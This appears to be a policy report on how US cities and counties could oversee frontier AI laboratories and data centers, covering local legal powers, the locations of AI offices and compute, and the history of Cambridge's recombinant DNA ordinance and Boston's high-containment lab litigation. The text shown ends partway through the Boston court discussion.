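# Local and municipal oversight of frontier AI laboratories and data centers

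## What can a local government regulate, and where is advanced AI built?

Local oversight of frontier AI means cities, counties and towns using their powers over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and over the data centers those companies rely on. American localities have supervised hazardous work within their borders since the 1970s, including gene splicing, nuclear power and weapons work. Since 2025, many have restricted data centers, and some city politicians have turned their attention to AI laboratories. How much a locality can regulate depends partly on state law, which gives some localities much more power than others, and partly on geography, because developers usually design models in one place and run them in another.

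### Where local power comes from

The US Constitution does not mention local governments, as the National League of Cities notes. States hold the police power, the general authority to make rules protecting health, safety and welfare. The federal government has only the specific powers that the Constitution lists. Counties, cities and towns have whatever share of the police power their state gives them.

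Some states give local governments very little power. In an 1868 railroad case, the Iowa judge John F. Dillon set out what is now called Dillon's Rule. Under it, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily imply, and those indispensable to its purposes. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a local government has a power, courts rule that it does not. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1907 and added that a state may withdraw a city's powers or abolish the city, according to *What is Home Rule?*, a guide from the Massachusetts state government.

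Home rule gives local governments a broad grant of self-government instead of listing their powers one by one. Missouri adopted the first such provision in 1875, and almost every state now has one in some form. California's is among the broadest. Its constitution lets a city or county enforce "all local, police, sanitary, and other ordinances" that do not conflict with state law, and the court in *A & B Cattle Co. v. City of Escondido* treated this power as equal in breadth to the legislature's own. Massachusetts granted home rule in 1966 but kept more control. A town must send each new by-law to the state attorney general, who has 90 days to strike it down if it conflicts with state law.

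Most states mix the two approaches. In 2003, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted 39 states that used Dillon's Rule, eight of them for only some municipalities, and ten that did not use it. Tennessee still applies the rule, but not to its home rule cities, according to MTAS, a University of Tennessee service that advises local officials.

Counties often have less power than cities, which matters for AI because many data centers are built outside city limits. In Texas, for example, cities can zone land, but counties typically cannot block development. When Hill County paused data center projects anyway in May 2026, a developer sued it for $100 million, and the commissioners dropped the pause two weeks after adopting it, as Goldenstein (2026) reported in the *Texas Tribune*. The developer argued in its lawsuit that Texas counties have no inherent police power, according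 to the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

### The tools

Local governments mostly reach builders and businesses through six ordinary instruments.

- Zoning is local law that divides land into districts and fixes the uses open to owners in each. Atlanta bars data centers from the district around its Beltline, one of several examples in AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a policy group that favors such limits.
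- A conditional-use permit is case-by-case permission for a land use, which a local body can refuse or attach conditions to. Chelan County, Washington, grants one only if the project fits the county's long-term land use plan.
- A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving a kind of project while officials write rules. Most run 6 to 12 months, according to Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*; Coweta County, Georgia, halted data centers for 180 days.
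- A business license is permission to operate, which a government can tie to how the owner behaves. Bars need one to sell alcohol, though in Massachusetts a town must get the state's permission before it can issue liquor licenses.
- Health and fire inspectors enforce safety codes inside a building. A fire marshal who finds blocked exits can order the occupant to clear them or close.
- A city that owns its water, sewer or electric utility sets the terms of connection. Issaquah, Washington, charged a developer full connection fees once an agreement that had reduced them ended, and the state Court of Appeals upheld the charges.

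Most of these instruments apply to land and buildings, but a council with broad police power can also regulate conduct directly. In 2025, for example, Fresno County, California, made it an offense for most people to possess commercial copper wire stripped of its coating, because thieves were stealing wire from farm equipment.

### Vested rights and preemption

A local government can use a valid regulatory tool and still lose, either because it acted too late or because a higher level of government had already acted.

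Timing matters because developers can gain a vested right to finish a project under the rules in force when they got their permit or, in some states, when they applied. In most states the developer must hold a permit and have done substantial work in reliance on it. Washington protects developers earlier, from the day they file a complete building permit application, according to MRSC's *Vested Rights*, a guide for that state's local officials. In 2009 the state supreme court held that a developer in Bonney Lake had no right to the old zoning because it had applied for site plan review but not yet for a building permit when the council rezoned the land. Vested rights in Washington do not cover utility connection charges or impact fees, so a city can still raise those for a project whose zoning it can no longer change.

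Data center developers now rely on the same doctrine. ECO TIP West alleges that it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt (MW) site after Chatham County, North Carolina, issued a zoning permit confirming that its land could be used that way. The county then adopted a moratorium, and the company is suing to overturn it, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

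Preemption occurs when state or federal law displaces a local rule. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), written for the US Congress, describes the three kinds that lawyers distinguish. The categories come from disputes between federal and state law, but courts ask much the same questions when deciding whether a state law preempts a local one.

Express preemption is the simplest kind. The legislature writes into the statute that other governments may not regulate the subject. The exact wording can decide a case. In 1981 California declared that its law on the sale and possession of large spray paint cans displaced all local rules. In 1988 the legislature extended the law to cans of every size but did not repeat the declaration. Los Angeles then ordered shops to keep spray paint out of customers' reach, and paint manufacturers sued. In *Sherwin-Williams Co. v. City of Los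 Angeles*, Mosk (1993) wrote for the state supreme court, which upheld the city's ordinance because the newer act did not contain the declaration. The chief justice dissented, arguing that the 1981 declaration still governed.

Field preemption occurs without such a declaration, when the higher government regulates a subject so thoroughly, or has so dominant an interest in it, that courts infer it left no room for lower governments to regulate. The US Supreme Court has applied field preemption to nuclear safety.

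Conflict preemption applies when a person cannot obey both a local rule and the higher law, or when the local rule obstructs the higher law's purpose. In California, the test is whether the local rule contradicts state law, and in 1920 the state's courts threw out a local speed limit because it was lower than the state's.

Overlap with state law does not by itself invalidate a local rule. California already punishes theft and the receipt of stolen goods, yet Bonta and Lee (2026), the state's attorney general and a deputy, concluded that Fresno County's copper wire ordinance could stand because it targeted a narrower problem by different means. In cases about federal law, the Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not intend to displace states' traditional police powers unless it makes that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has invoked this presumption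 inconsistently, so a city cannot count on it.

### Offices in a few cities

Frontier developers' staff work in ordinary office buildings, a large share of them in San Francisco. OpenAI passed a million square feet there in early 2026, when it subleased about 280,000 square feet of the former Dropbox headquarters in Mission Bay, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* (2026). It had already taken over two Mission Bay buildings from Uber in 2023, and it has since leased a campus in Silicon Valley, as Bisnow reported.

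Anthropic has grown faster still, from 160 people in one small building in 2023 to roughly 5,300 staff by late September 2026, and it now leases nearly a million square feet downtown (Kaufman, 2026, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*). Its new headquarters at 300 Howard Street opens in stages during 2027. In the meantime, some of its staff will work at 405 Howard, a tower that also houses a large law firm (The Real Deal, 2026). Anthropic has also leased a whole 16-story building in New York.

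Among other developers, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Meta has its in Menlo Park, south of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reported that both companies were looking for more office space in Dublin at the end of 2025.

Anthropic recently leased a warehouse in San Francisco's Mission District, and in December 2026 a member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, responded by pushing for zoning limits on AI laboratories in protected industrial districts, according to Maxwell (2026), in *SF Leaders Consider Restricting AI Labs In Industrial Districts*. The stated worries were job losses and the displacement of existing businesses and residents.

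### Computers somewhere else

AI models are trained and run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips. Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is the computation that runs it for users. The chips use so much electricity that the industry measures the size of its sites in megawatts (MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

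Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits, tracked 99 of them in late November 2026. Texas had 15, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. The group also covers sites abroad, including two in Malaysia. These were the five largest by the power available to their computing hardware:

| Site | Location | Owner | Power (MW) |
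|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 |

The ranking is uncertain because Epoch expects only about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the gap between first and second place is smaller than that. The ranking will also change soon, as Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

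The company that owns a data center is often not the one whose models run there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google and, since 2026, from CoreWeave and SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic uses a data center in New Carlisle and OpenAI uses one in Abilene, but neither company owns the site it uses.

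Training is also a smaller part of the work than headlines might suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and development and inference. Within research and development, most computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, or around $480 million out of $5 billion. One data center can host all of these jobs at once, and an official looking at the building or its electricity bill would struggle to tell them apart.

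### Who holds which lever

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco runs an experiment on chips in New Carlisle, Indiana. San Francisco has authority over the researcher's office and, in principle, the work done there, because California's grant of police power covers activity within city limits, but it has no authority over the chips. Indiana's local governments can regulate the land and buildings that house the chips, subject to state law, but Amazon is the company that needs their approval, and the researcher works outside the county.

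The two places also differ in when they can act. An office employer can sign a new lease in another city within months, so a city that presses too hard may lose the staff. A data center cannot move once built, but vested rights limit what its host can impose by then, so the host has the most leverage before construction, when the developer can still choose another county. That window can be short, since the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Afterward the host is left mainly with inspections, utility charges and the conditions it wrote into the permit.

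## How did Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulate genetic engineering, and did it work?

Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city of about 100,000 people and home to Harvard and MIT, passed the first American local law on genetic engineering in 1977. The law covered recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous the work was. The city council paused some experiments, asked a panel of residents to study them, and then allowed them under conditions that the city still enforces in revised form.

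Biologists had raised the alarm themselves. In 1974 many agreed to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 met at the Asilomar conference center in California to settle the terms for resuming them. Their worries centered on *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that laboratories used to carry foreign genes. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a working group at the meeting identified three dangers: the altered bacterium might make a toxic product, the new DNA might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places, or the DNA might enter plant or animal cells and change them.

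The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar terms into guidelines and released them on June 23, 1976. The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, the least strict level, to P4. A P3 laboratory had controlled access and negative air pressure, so that air flowed inward. A P4 laboratory also had air locks, showers for staff, and treatment for its waste and exhaust air. Biological containment meant using weakened strains that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

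### Harvard's laboratory and the moratorium

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in its Biological Laboratories building. The city's construction process required a public meeting, which Harvard advertised in the classified section of a local newspaper in February 1976, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* by the MIT historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler (2025). The notice mentioned animal cells, tumors and viruses but not gene splicing, and few people came to the meeting.

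Opposition started inside Harvard, where several biologists objected on safety grounds and one said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory. Worried scientists invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review the plan. On June 8 a weekly newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, ran a cover story titled "Biohazards at Harvard." The city manager told the paper that no one had raised a health issue about the laboratory and that the city therefore had no need to get involved.

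Mayor Alfred Vellucci disagreed. He had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking shortage. He called a public hearing for June 23, which happened to be the day NIH released its guidelines. Scientists from Harvard, MIT and NIH testified before a packed chamber. Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country, and Councilor David Clem asked a similar question.

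Scheffler argues that the hearings had a lasting effect because Vellucci and his colleagues treated gene splicing as a matter of municipal public health, whereas most people had until then discussed it as a question of national research policy or a risk to laboratory workers. This change mattered legally because Massachusetts towns could already use their police power to "remove or prevent" causes of sickness, so Cambridge did not have to ask the state for new authority over research. The state's highest court took a similarly broad view of that power in the 1980s, when it upheld the city's ban on nerve agents.

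At a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by a group of left-wing scientists who opposed the research. Some later accounts wrongly describe a halt to all gene splicing in the city. The group thought the council had done too little. Work that NIH rated as less dangerous continued at both universities with almost no physical barriers, and the group pointed out that NIH had not based its ratings on experimental measurements of risk. It also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

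The council later extended the moratorium by three months. Researchers observed it voluntarily, and some residents took their cooperation as a sign of guilt, according to Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private companies (Cambridge Day, 2026).

### How the review board worked

The council also voted to create a citizen review board, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and left its design to the city manager, James Sullivan, who explained his choices in a letter dated August 6 (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had urged him to combine supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens. He rejected this because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists, but the dispute had begun among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed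 views. He also worried about letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them.

Sullivan therefore appointed nine residents "from different walks of life." The health commissioner, Francis Comunale, was the first chair. The other members included an infectious disease physician, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University. Several worked in health, but none was a research biologist. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so at least one member already had views on the question.

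Sullivan limited the board to deciding whether gene splicing at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. It would review the NIH guidelines, the methods for checking that laboratories followed them, and the plans for accidents such as fires. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory designs and reports from their own biohazard committees. It could not set rules. Its findings went to the health commissioner, and the council made the final decision.

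The members met twice a week for about four months and heard arguments from each side, as a jury would. They took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They also visited MIT, where the biologist Phillip Sharp explained what researchers there planned to do, as he recalled in *From Controversy to Cure*. Scientists campaigned outside the hearings too, setting up street counters and inviting council representatives into their laboratories.

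The board reported unanimously in December 1976 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some further conditions. It declined to address the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its job, but insisted that scientists should not settle the risks and benefits among themselves. Members believed that their independence had helped them. A panel of scientists might have worried that the universities would lose grants or researchers if the city banned the work, but the members never did.

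### What the 1977 ordinance required

On February 7, 1977, Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which the council rejected. He then joined the other eight councilors in voting for the board's recommendations, but filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the research, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Ackermann, who had steered the measure through the council, argued that a ban would not work because scientists would do the research "in their basements in Belmont," a neighboring town.

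The main clause of the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required all gene splicing in the city to follow the NIH guidelines strictly, along with any health regulations that the commissioner might add. The council then went beyond NIH in several ways:

- **Manual and training.** Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures at every containment level, submit it to the city, and train all laboratory staff.
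- **Institutional committees.** NIH already required each institution to have a biohazard committee. Cambridge required these committees to include a technician and at least one community member who had no tie to the institution and whom the city's Health Policy Board had approved.
- **Double containment.** Every P3 experiment had to use a weakened biological system that NIH had certified at a level called EK2 or higher.
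- **Testing.** Institutions had to check that their host organisms were pure strains, and test the organisms they created for resistance to common antibiotics.
- **Worker health.** Institutions had to make a good faith effort to detect whether organisms were surviving in their workers' bodies, including in the gut. They had to investigate any unusual illness among workers and report it to the commissioner.
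- **Pests.** Rooms used for P2 and P3 work had to be effectively free of rodents and insects.
- **A ceiling.** The council prohibited any experiment that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2, which ruled out P4 work.

The council created a standing committee, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, to enforce these rules. It consisted of the health commissioner, a representative of the Health Policy Board and at least three people appointed by the city manager. It reviewed every proposed experiment for compliance, visited laboratories, and had to set up a way for laboratory staff to report violations. If NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the change applied in Cambridge only if the committee approved it. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the facility.

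The fine was trivial for Harvard or MIT, but closure was a serious threat. The council did not settle who would pay for the committee. Vellucci wanted the two universities to cover its costs, which he estimated at $11,000 to $24,000 a year. Another councilor suggested that a regulator funded by the institutions it supervised would have a conflict of interest.

Making the NIH guidelines binding on everyone mattered because NIH could impose them only on research it funded. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* describe them as governing NIH-supported research. Harvard and MIT already had to follow them, so in 1977 the main clause changed little for them, and only the extra conditions added a burden. A privately funded company faced no federal rule, but in Cambridge it now had to meet the same standards as a university.

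### A lapsed law and the first companies

In 1978 the council passed an ordinance to create the post of health commissioner, and its wording accidentally repealed the gene-splicing rules without anyone noticing. The committee also lost members, and in the spring of 1979 its chair reported that the city would have no properly constituted committee to enforce the rules.

The mistake came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a new Swiss biotechnology company, wrote to the committee about opening a laboratory in East Cambridge. In November the council passed the original ordinance again and revived the review board to study manufacturing. McKibben reports in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that Vellucci suspected someone connected with the universities had tampered with the law. Vellucci also proposed barring private companies from P3 work.

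Manufacturing would produce far more bacterial waste than academic research, a problem the 1977 council had not considered. Academic researchers usually grew bacteria in volumes of less than 10 liters. A pilot plant needed at least ten times as much, and full production needed thousands of liters, all of which eventually became waste. Board members discovered that wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old ran under much of the neighborhood and often leaked into basements. No one could say whether Biogen's laboratory would connect to them. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste on site.

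Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It bargained hard only against renewing its permit through a public review every year, because the city could then withdraw permission after the company had spent millions of dollars on a building. The council agreed to annual inspections instead. In April 1981 it passed the extended ordinance 8-1, with Vellucci opposed, as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported. Companies doing large-scale work had to follow the NIH guidelines, provide health checks for employees and warn the city before starting riskier research. The council also dropped its earlier reluctance about funding and made companies and universities pay for a professional enforcement staff.

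The council rewrote the rules again in 1993. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) kept the basic structure but spelled out how permits and enforcement would work.

| | 1977 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Committee reviews each proposal | Annual permit for each institution or company |
| Upper limit | P3 with EK2 | No work at BL4, the later name for P4 |
| Accidents | Report unusual illnesses among workers | Report serious releases within 24 hours, other significant accidents and violations within 30 days |
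| Fine | $200 a day | $300 per violation, each day counted separately |
| Closure | Commissioner may close a facility in violation | Immediate closure for a severe threat, with a hearing afterward |
| Cost | Unsettled | Permit holders share it |
| Changes by NIH | Lower containment levels need city approval | Commissioner has 60 days to object |

The 1993 council also planned for federal withdrawal. If NIH ever abolished its guidelines, the last version would remain in force in Cambridge.

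### Compliance and accidents

By June 2026 about 130 biotechnology companies held permits in Cambridge, according to Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health. Lipson has chaired the oversight committee, now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, since 1998. *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector* (Lipson, 2023) describes the system for other local officials. Applicants present their research, floor plans and safety practices. Inspectors check how waste leaves the building, whether safety cabinets are currently certified, and the minutes of the company's own biosafety committee. Permit holders must report exposures such as bites, punctures and cuts. The local rules fill a gap for private laboratories, which are still exempt from the NIH requirements that come with federal money.

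There is little evidence on how well laboratories have complied. Scheffler mentions no fine or closure under the ordinance, but that could reflect good compliance, informal enforcement or weak enforcement. The lapse from 1978 to 1980 suggests that the city paid little attention once the controversy died down, although Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines.

The best-documented accident happened on June 4, 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. Biogen was then negotiating with the city for permission to build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria in volumes 100 times larger than the rules allowed. Although the company said the organism was not dangerous, its president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered pointed questions from city officials. The ordinance had not prevented the mistake, but the city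 had a regulator to question the company. The pilot plant opened a year later.

Another time, someone at Biogen accidentally set off a fire alarm, and Cambridge firefighters refused to enter the building because, despite years of permits and inspections, they did not know what was inside. Lipson now advises towns to introduce their fire departments to any laboratory working at BSL-3, the modern equivalent of P3, and to hold drills there.

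No known public health crisis has come from gene splicing in Cambridge or anywhere else. That is reassuring about the technology, but it is weak evidence that the ordinance worked, since places without local rules have the same record.

### Did the city slow research down?

The moratorium itself caused little delay. MIT's laboratories were ready in late December 1976, about six weeks before the council lifted the restrictions, but Harvard's would not be finished until June, The Harvard Crimson reported after the vote. Harvard therefore had no P3 laboratory where it could have started work sooner, although the dispute may have slowed construction.

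The permanent rules caused more trouble, because the city required stronger biological containment than NIH did. The MIT virologist and Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained to his provost that the ordinance forbade experiments that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, acknowledged that many biologists felt severely handicapped compared with colleagues elsewhere, but he was unsympathetic. He thought that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, scientists had a reason to create them.

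Harvard biologists without a P3 laboratory borrowed space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and farther away. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, feared that the rules would delay him and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare research center. This displacement, the movement of a refused project to another jurisdiction, was easy because the work needed only modest equipment and other laboratories would lend space. However, Gilbert stayed at Harvard, and Scheffler records no large departure of university biologists from the city.

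### Did the rules help build an industry?

Biotechnology companies began arriving soon after the city extended its rules to them, and Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of the industry in the world. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008, *European Planning Studies*) argues that the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry. It points to an open process that informed residents and involved them in the decision. The paper is an interpretive history, so its explanation is plausible, but it does not measure how many companies the ordinance attracted.

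The strongest evidence for their view comes from Biogen's internal documents, which Scheffler examined. One investor warned in 1980 that the city's committee would limit the company's activities and suggested neighboring towns. Biogen's vice president for finance looked into them but found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden had raised concerns about the work. He reported that Cambridge had stricter rules but that "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the surrounding communities remained uncertain.

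Another company, the Genetics Institute, learned this by experience. It first chose a building in Somerville, which had never passed a gene-splicing law. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, and the mayor proposed an ordinance modeled on Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* reported that the company withdrew its application. It then tried Boston, where hundreds of Mission Hill residents attended hearings and a city councilor introduced an ordinance. The company did open a laboratory there, but needed more room for manufacturing and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

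Lenders also came to value the permits. Venture capitalists would pay for scientists but not for buildings, and laboratories cost up to four times as much as ordinary offices. Companies therefore needed bank loans, which were hard to get without products or profits. Banks and landlords worried that local opposition would delay construction, so they asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had completed the approval process. Two-thirds of the Massachusetts biotechnology companies surveyed in 1990 said they were concerned that local regulation would be an obstacle. The state's industry association responded by promoting ordinances based on the NIH guidelines, and since 2009 it has rated towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they are for laboratories. A town's surest way to reach platinum was to pass an ordinance modeled on Cambridge's.

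The rules probably mattered less than this suggests, because the universities were the main attraction. Biogen's scientific advisers told their European colleagues that "vicinity to MIT or Harvard is of key importance," and the founders of the Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transportation. Cambridge's own health officials wrote in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) that many laboratories came because of the two universities and that others grew directly out of their faculties.

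Real estate also mattered. David Clem, who had questioned the scientists as a councilor in 1976, returned in the 1980s as a developer. He and his partners mortgaged their homes to convert an old hose factory near MIT into offices and laboratories, which they rented to small companies at a discount. Federal tax credits covered up to a quarter of the cost of such renovations. Clem succeeded because he saw that young companies wanted to be within walking distance of the universities, while most developers were still building suburban research parks, according to *David Clem* (Scheffler, 2023). The city wanted the companies too. It had been losing manufacturing jobs for decades, and a 1980 state law limiting property taxes made new commercial buildings more valuable to its budget. Before one vote, Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the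 public hearing but wanted the company to come.

The biotechnology industry could evidently grow without the kind of settled local law that Cambridge had. The San Francisco Bay Area became a major biotechnology center at the same time, and companies there tried to avoid local rules. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared that other communities would demand regulation. Cetus put its gene-splicing laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, and when Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that the city would not enforce them.

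The ordinance had lapsed when Biogen chose Cambridge, so the company cannot have been relying on a law in force. It seems to have valued that residents and officials had already debated genetic engineering and that the city was unlikely to reopen the debate. The controversy that Cambridge started had partly caused the uncertainty in neighboring towns.

Clem told GBH News in 2026 that settled rules were the reason Cambridge became "the go-to place," and Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, said they removed a lot of uncertainty. Both men helped build the industry and knew the alternatives, so their testimony deserves some weight, but they have an interest in the answer and were speaking decades after the event. On balance, the universities explain why companies wanted to be in or near Cambridge, and the rules help explain why they chose Cambridge over Somerville or Boston. There is little evidence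 that the ordinance created an industry that would otherwise have gone to another region, but much better evidence that it did not drive one away.

### Copies in other towns and no federal law

Ann Arbor, Michigan, considered regulating gene splicing before Cambridge did, and the publicity around the Cambridge hearings prompted similar debates from Princeton to Berkeley. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed their own laws, according to Cambridge Day. The states were Maryland and New York.

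Most of the copying happened in Massachusetts after 1980, when companies rather than universities were looking for sites. The City of Waltham (1981) passed its ordinance in January 1981, followed by Boston in July and Somerville later that year. Some towns borrowed Cambridge's wording directly. The Cambridge council had required conformity with the NIH "Guidelines," followed by the odd legal phrase "so called," which also appears in Waltham's ordinance and in the City of Newton's *Recombinant DNA Research*. Waltham also protected companies by exempting work already in progress from later changes to its health regulations. By 2024, 90 communities in Greater Boston had rules on gene splicing.

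Scheffler found that the number of local laws grew as concern about the hazard faded, because town leaders wanted laboratories and the industry told them a standard ordinance would help. The laws still let health officials inspect and close laboratories, but the people promoting the laws were often those who would be regulated.

By March 1977, Congress had two bills before it to regulate gene splicing, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. At first, observers expected some federal law to pass and argued only about its content. A law that covered private laboratories would have removed the main reason for local rules, and Congress could have added a clause preempting them.

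The bills failed largely because the danger came to seem smaller while Congress debated them. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous germ by accident. Biologists who had once asked for caution lobbied against legislation, and at the end of 1978 NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines. Congress never regulated private gene splicing, so Cambridge's ordinance survived and still covered work that federal law did not.

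### The hazard proved small

Critics can fairly say that Cambridge regulated a danger that barely existed. NIH relaxed its rules less than two years after the council wrote them into law. Neer, who helped extend the system to companies, now says that people came to realize DNA recombines in nature all the time. Clem credits the council only with ruling out germ warfare research in a P4 laboratory and making private researchers follow the same standards as those with NIH money.

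That judgment depends on knowledge the council did not have. In 1976 Nobel laureates disagreed about the risk, and the experiments that would settle the question were among those in dispute. The precaution also imposed little burden. It delayed MIT by about six weeks, sent a few experiments elsewhere and required a small committee. A moratorium lasting several years, or the ban Vellucci wanted, would have been much harder to defend once the evidence was available.

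Other critics thought the city had been too lenient. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified in 1976, still wishes the rules had been stronger. But he considers them a step forward for public and workplace health, and notes that they did not stop his colleagues from becoming rich.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on gene splicing from its early days and supports thorough regulation, thinks people were both too afraid of it and not afraid enough. He told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental releases and ignored the possibility that someone might engineer a dangerous organism on purpose. The ordinance reflected that focus. Its manuals, pest controls and worker health checks could reveal carelessness in a laboratory, but the city had not designed them to detect deliberate misuse.

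## What did local oversight achieve at high-containment biology laboratories?

High-containment laboratories handle germs that can kill the people who catch them. Cambridge banned BSL-4 laboratories, the strictest kind, in 1977, but neighboring Boston eventually allowed one. Boston University won federal money for its National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL) in September 2003 and began BSL-4 work almost 15 years later, in August 2018. Lawsuits by residents caused most of the delay, and the city's permit added to it. Two California cities had weaker tools. Davis opposed a BSL-4 laboratory before it had funding, and Reedley discovered a private laboratory by chance, which no federal regulator was monitoring.

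### An environmental report that left out the research

In October 2002 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, invited proposals for a national laboratory to study extremely dangerous pathogens. Boston University's medical center received the $128 million award on September 30, 2003, according to Saris (2013), the federal judge in the residents' later lawsuit, *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al*. The site was on Albany Street, in the densely populated South End and Roxbury neighborhoods. The BSL-4 rooms would take up only 13% of the building but accounted for nearly all of the community's concern, according to the National Research Council (2007), which advises American governments on science.

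State law required the developer, a partnership between the university and an affiliate of its hospital, to report on the project's environmental effects. Its draft report, filed on the day of the award, analyzed wind, shadows, solar glare and parking. It did not discuss the research, as Spina (2007) noted in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* when the dispute reached the state's highest court. A Roxbury group, Alternatives for Community & Environment, objected and asked the developer to consider less crowded locations. The state's environment secretary told the developer to respond to the group and analyze a worst-case accident.

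The developer chose anthrax for its accident analysis. Its consultants assumed that someone dropped a container, ten billion spores escaped, and every containment system failed. They calculated that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 spores, and concluded that the risk was practically zero. However, anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the analysis left out an outbreak, the accident that neighbors had most reason to fear. The final report also did not discuss other locations for the laboratory.

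On November 15, 2004, the secretary approved the report, which rated the risk of staff infections at the new laboratory as insignificant or negligible. Three days earlier, a state laboratory had confirmed that three of the university's researchers had caught rabbit fever from bacteria they were studying in a less strict BSL-2 laboratory. The disease does not spread between people, and the secretary later found no evidence that the university had concealed the infections.

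### What the courts required

Residents sued in state court over the state's review, and in May 2006 they sued NIH in federal court over its separate review. The state trial judge ruled for them on August 2, 2006, and the state's highest court upheld his decision on December 13, 2007.

The developer mainly argued that the law covered only likely harms and that a release of germs was very unlikely. Spina rejected this reading because the test was whether a release would be likely to cause damage if it happened, and in a crowded neighborhood it would. The court therefore found that the secretary had no rational basis for accepting a report that ignored contagious germs. It also faulted her for approving the report without an answer on other locations, because she had told the developer to address the group's letter.

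One justice, Robert Cordy, agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit the ruling's reach. He considered a BSL-4 laboratory almost unique and said that, although hospitals, prisons and food plants could also release germs, the ruling did not oblige the state to demand worst-case studies of them all.

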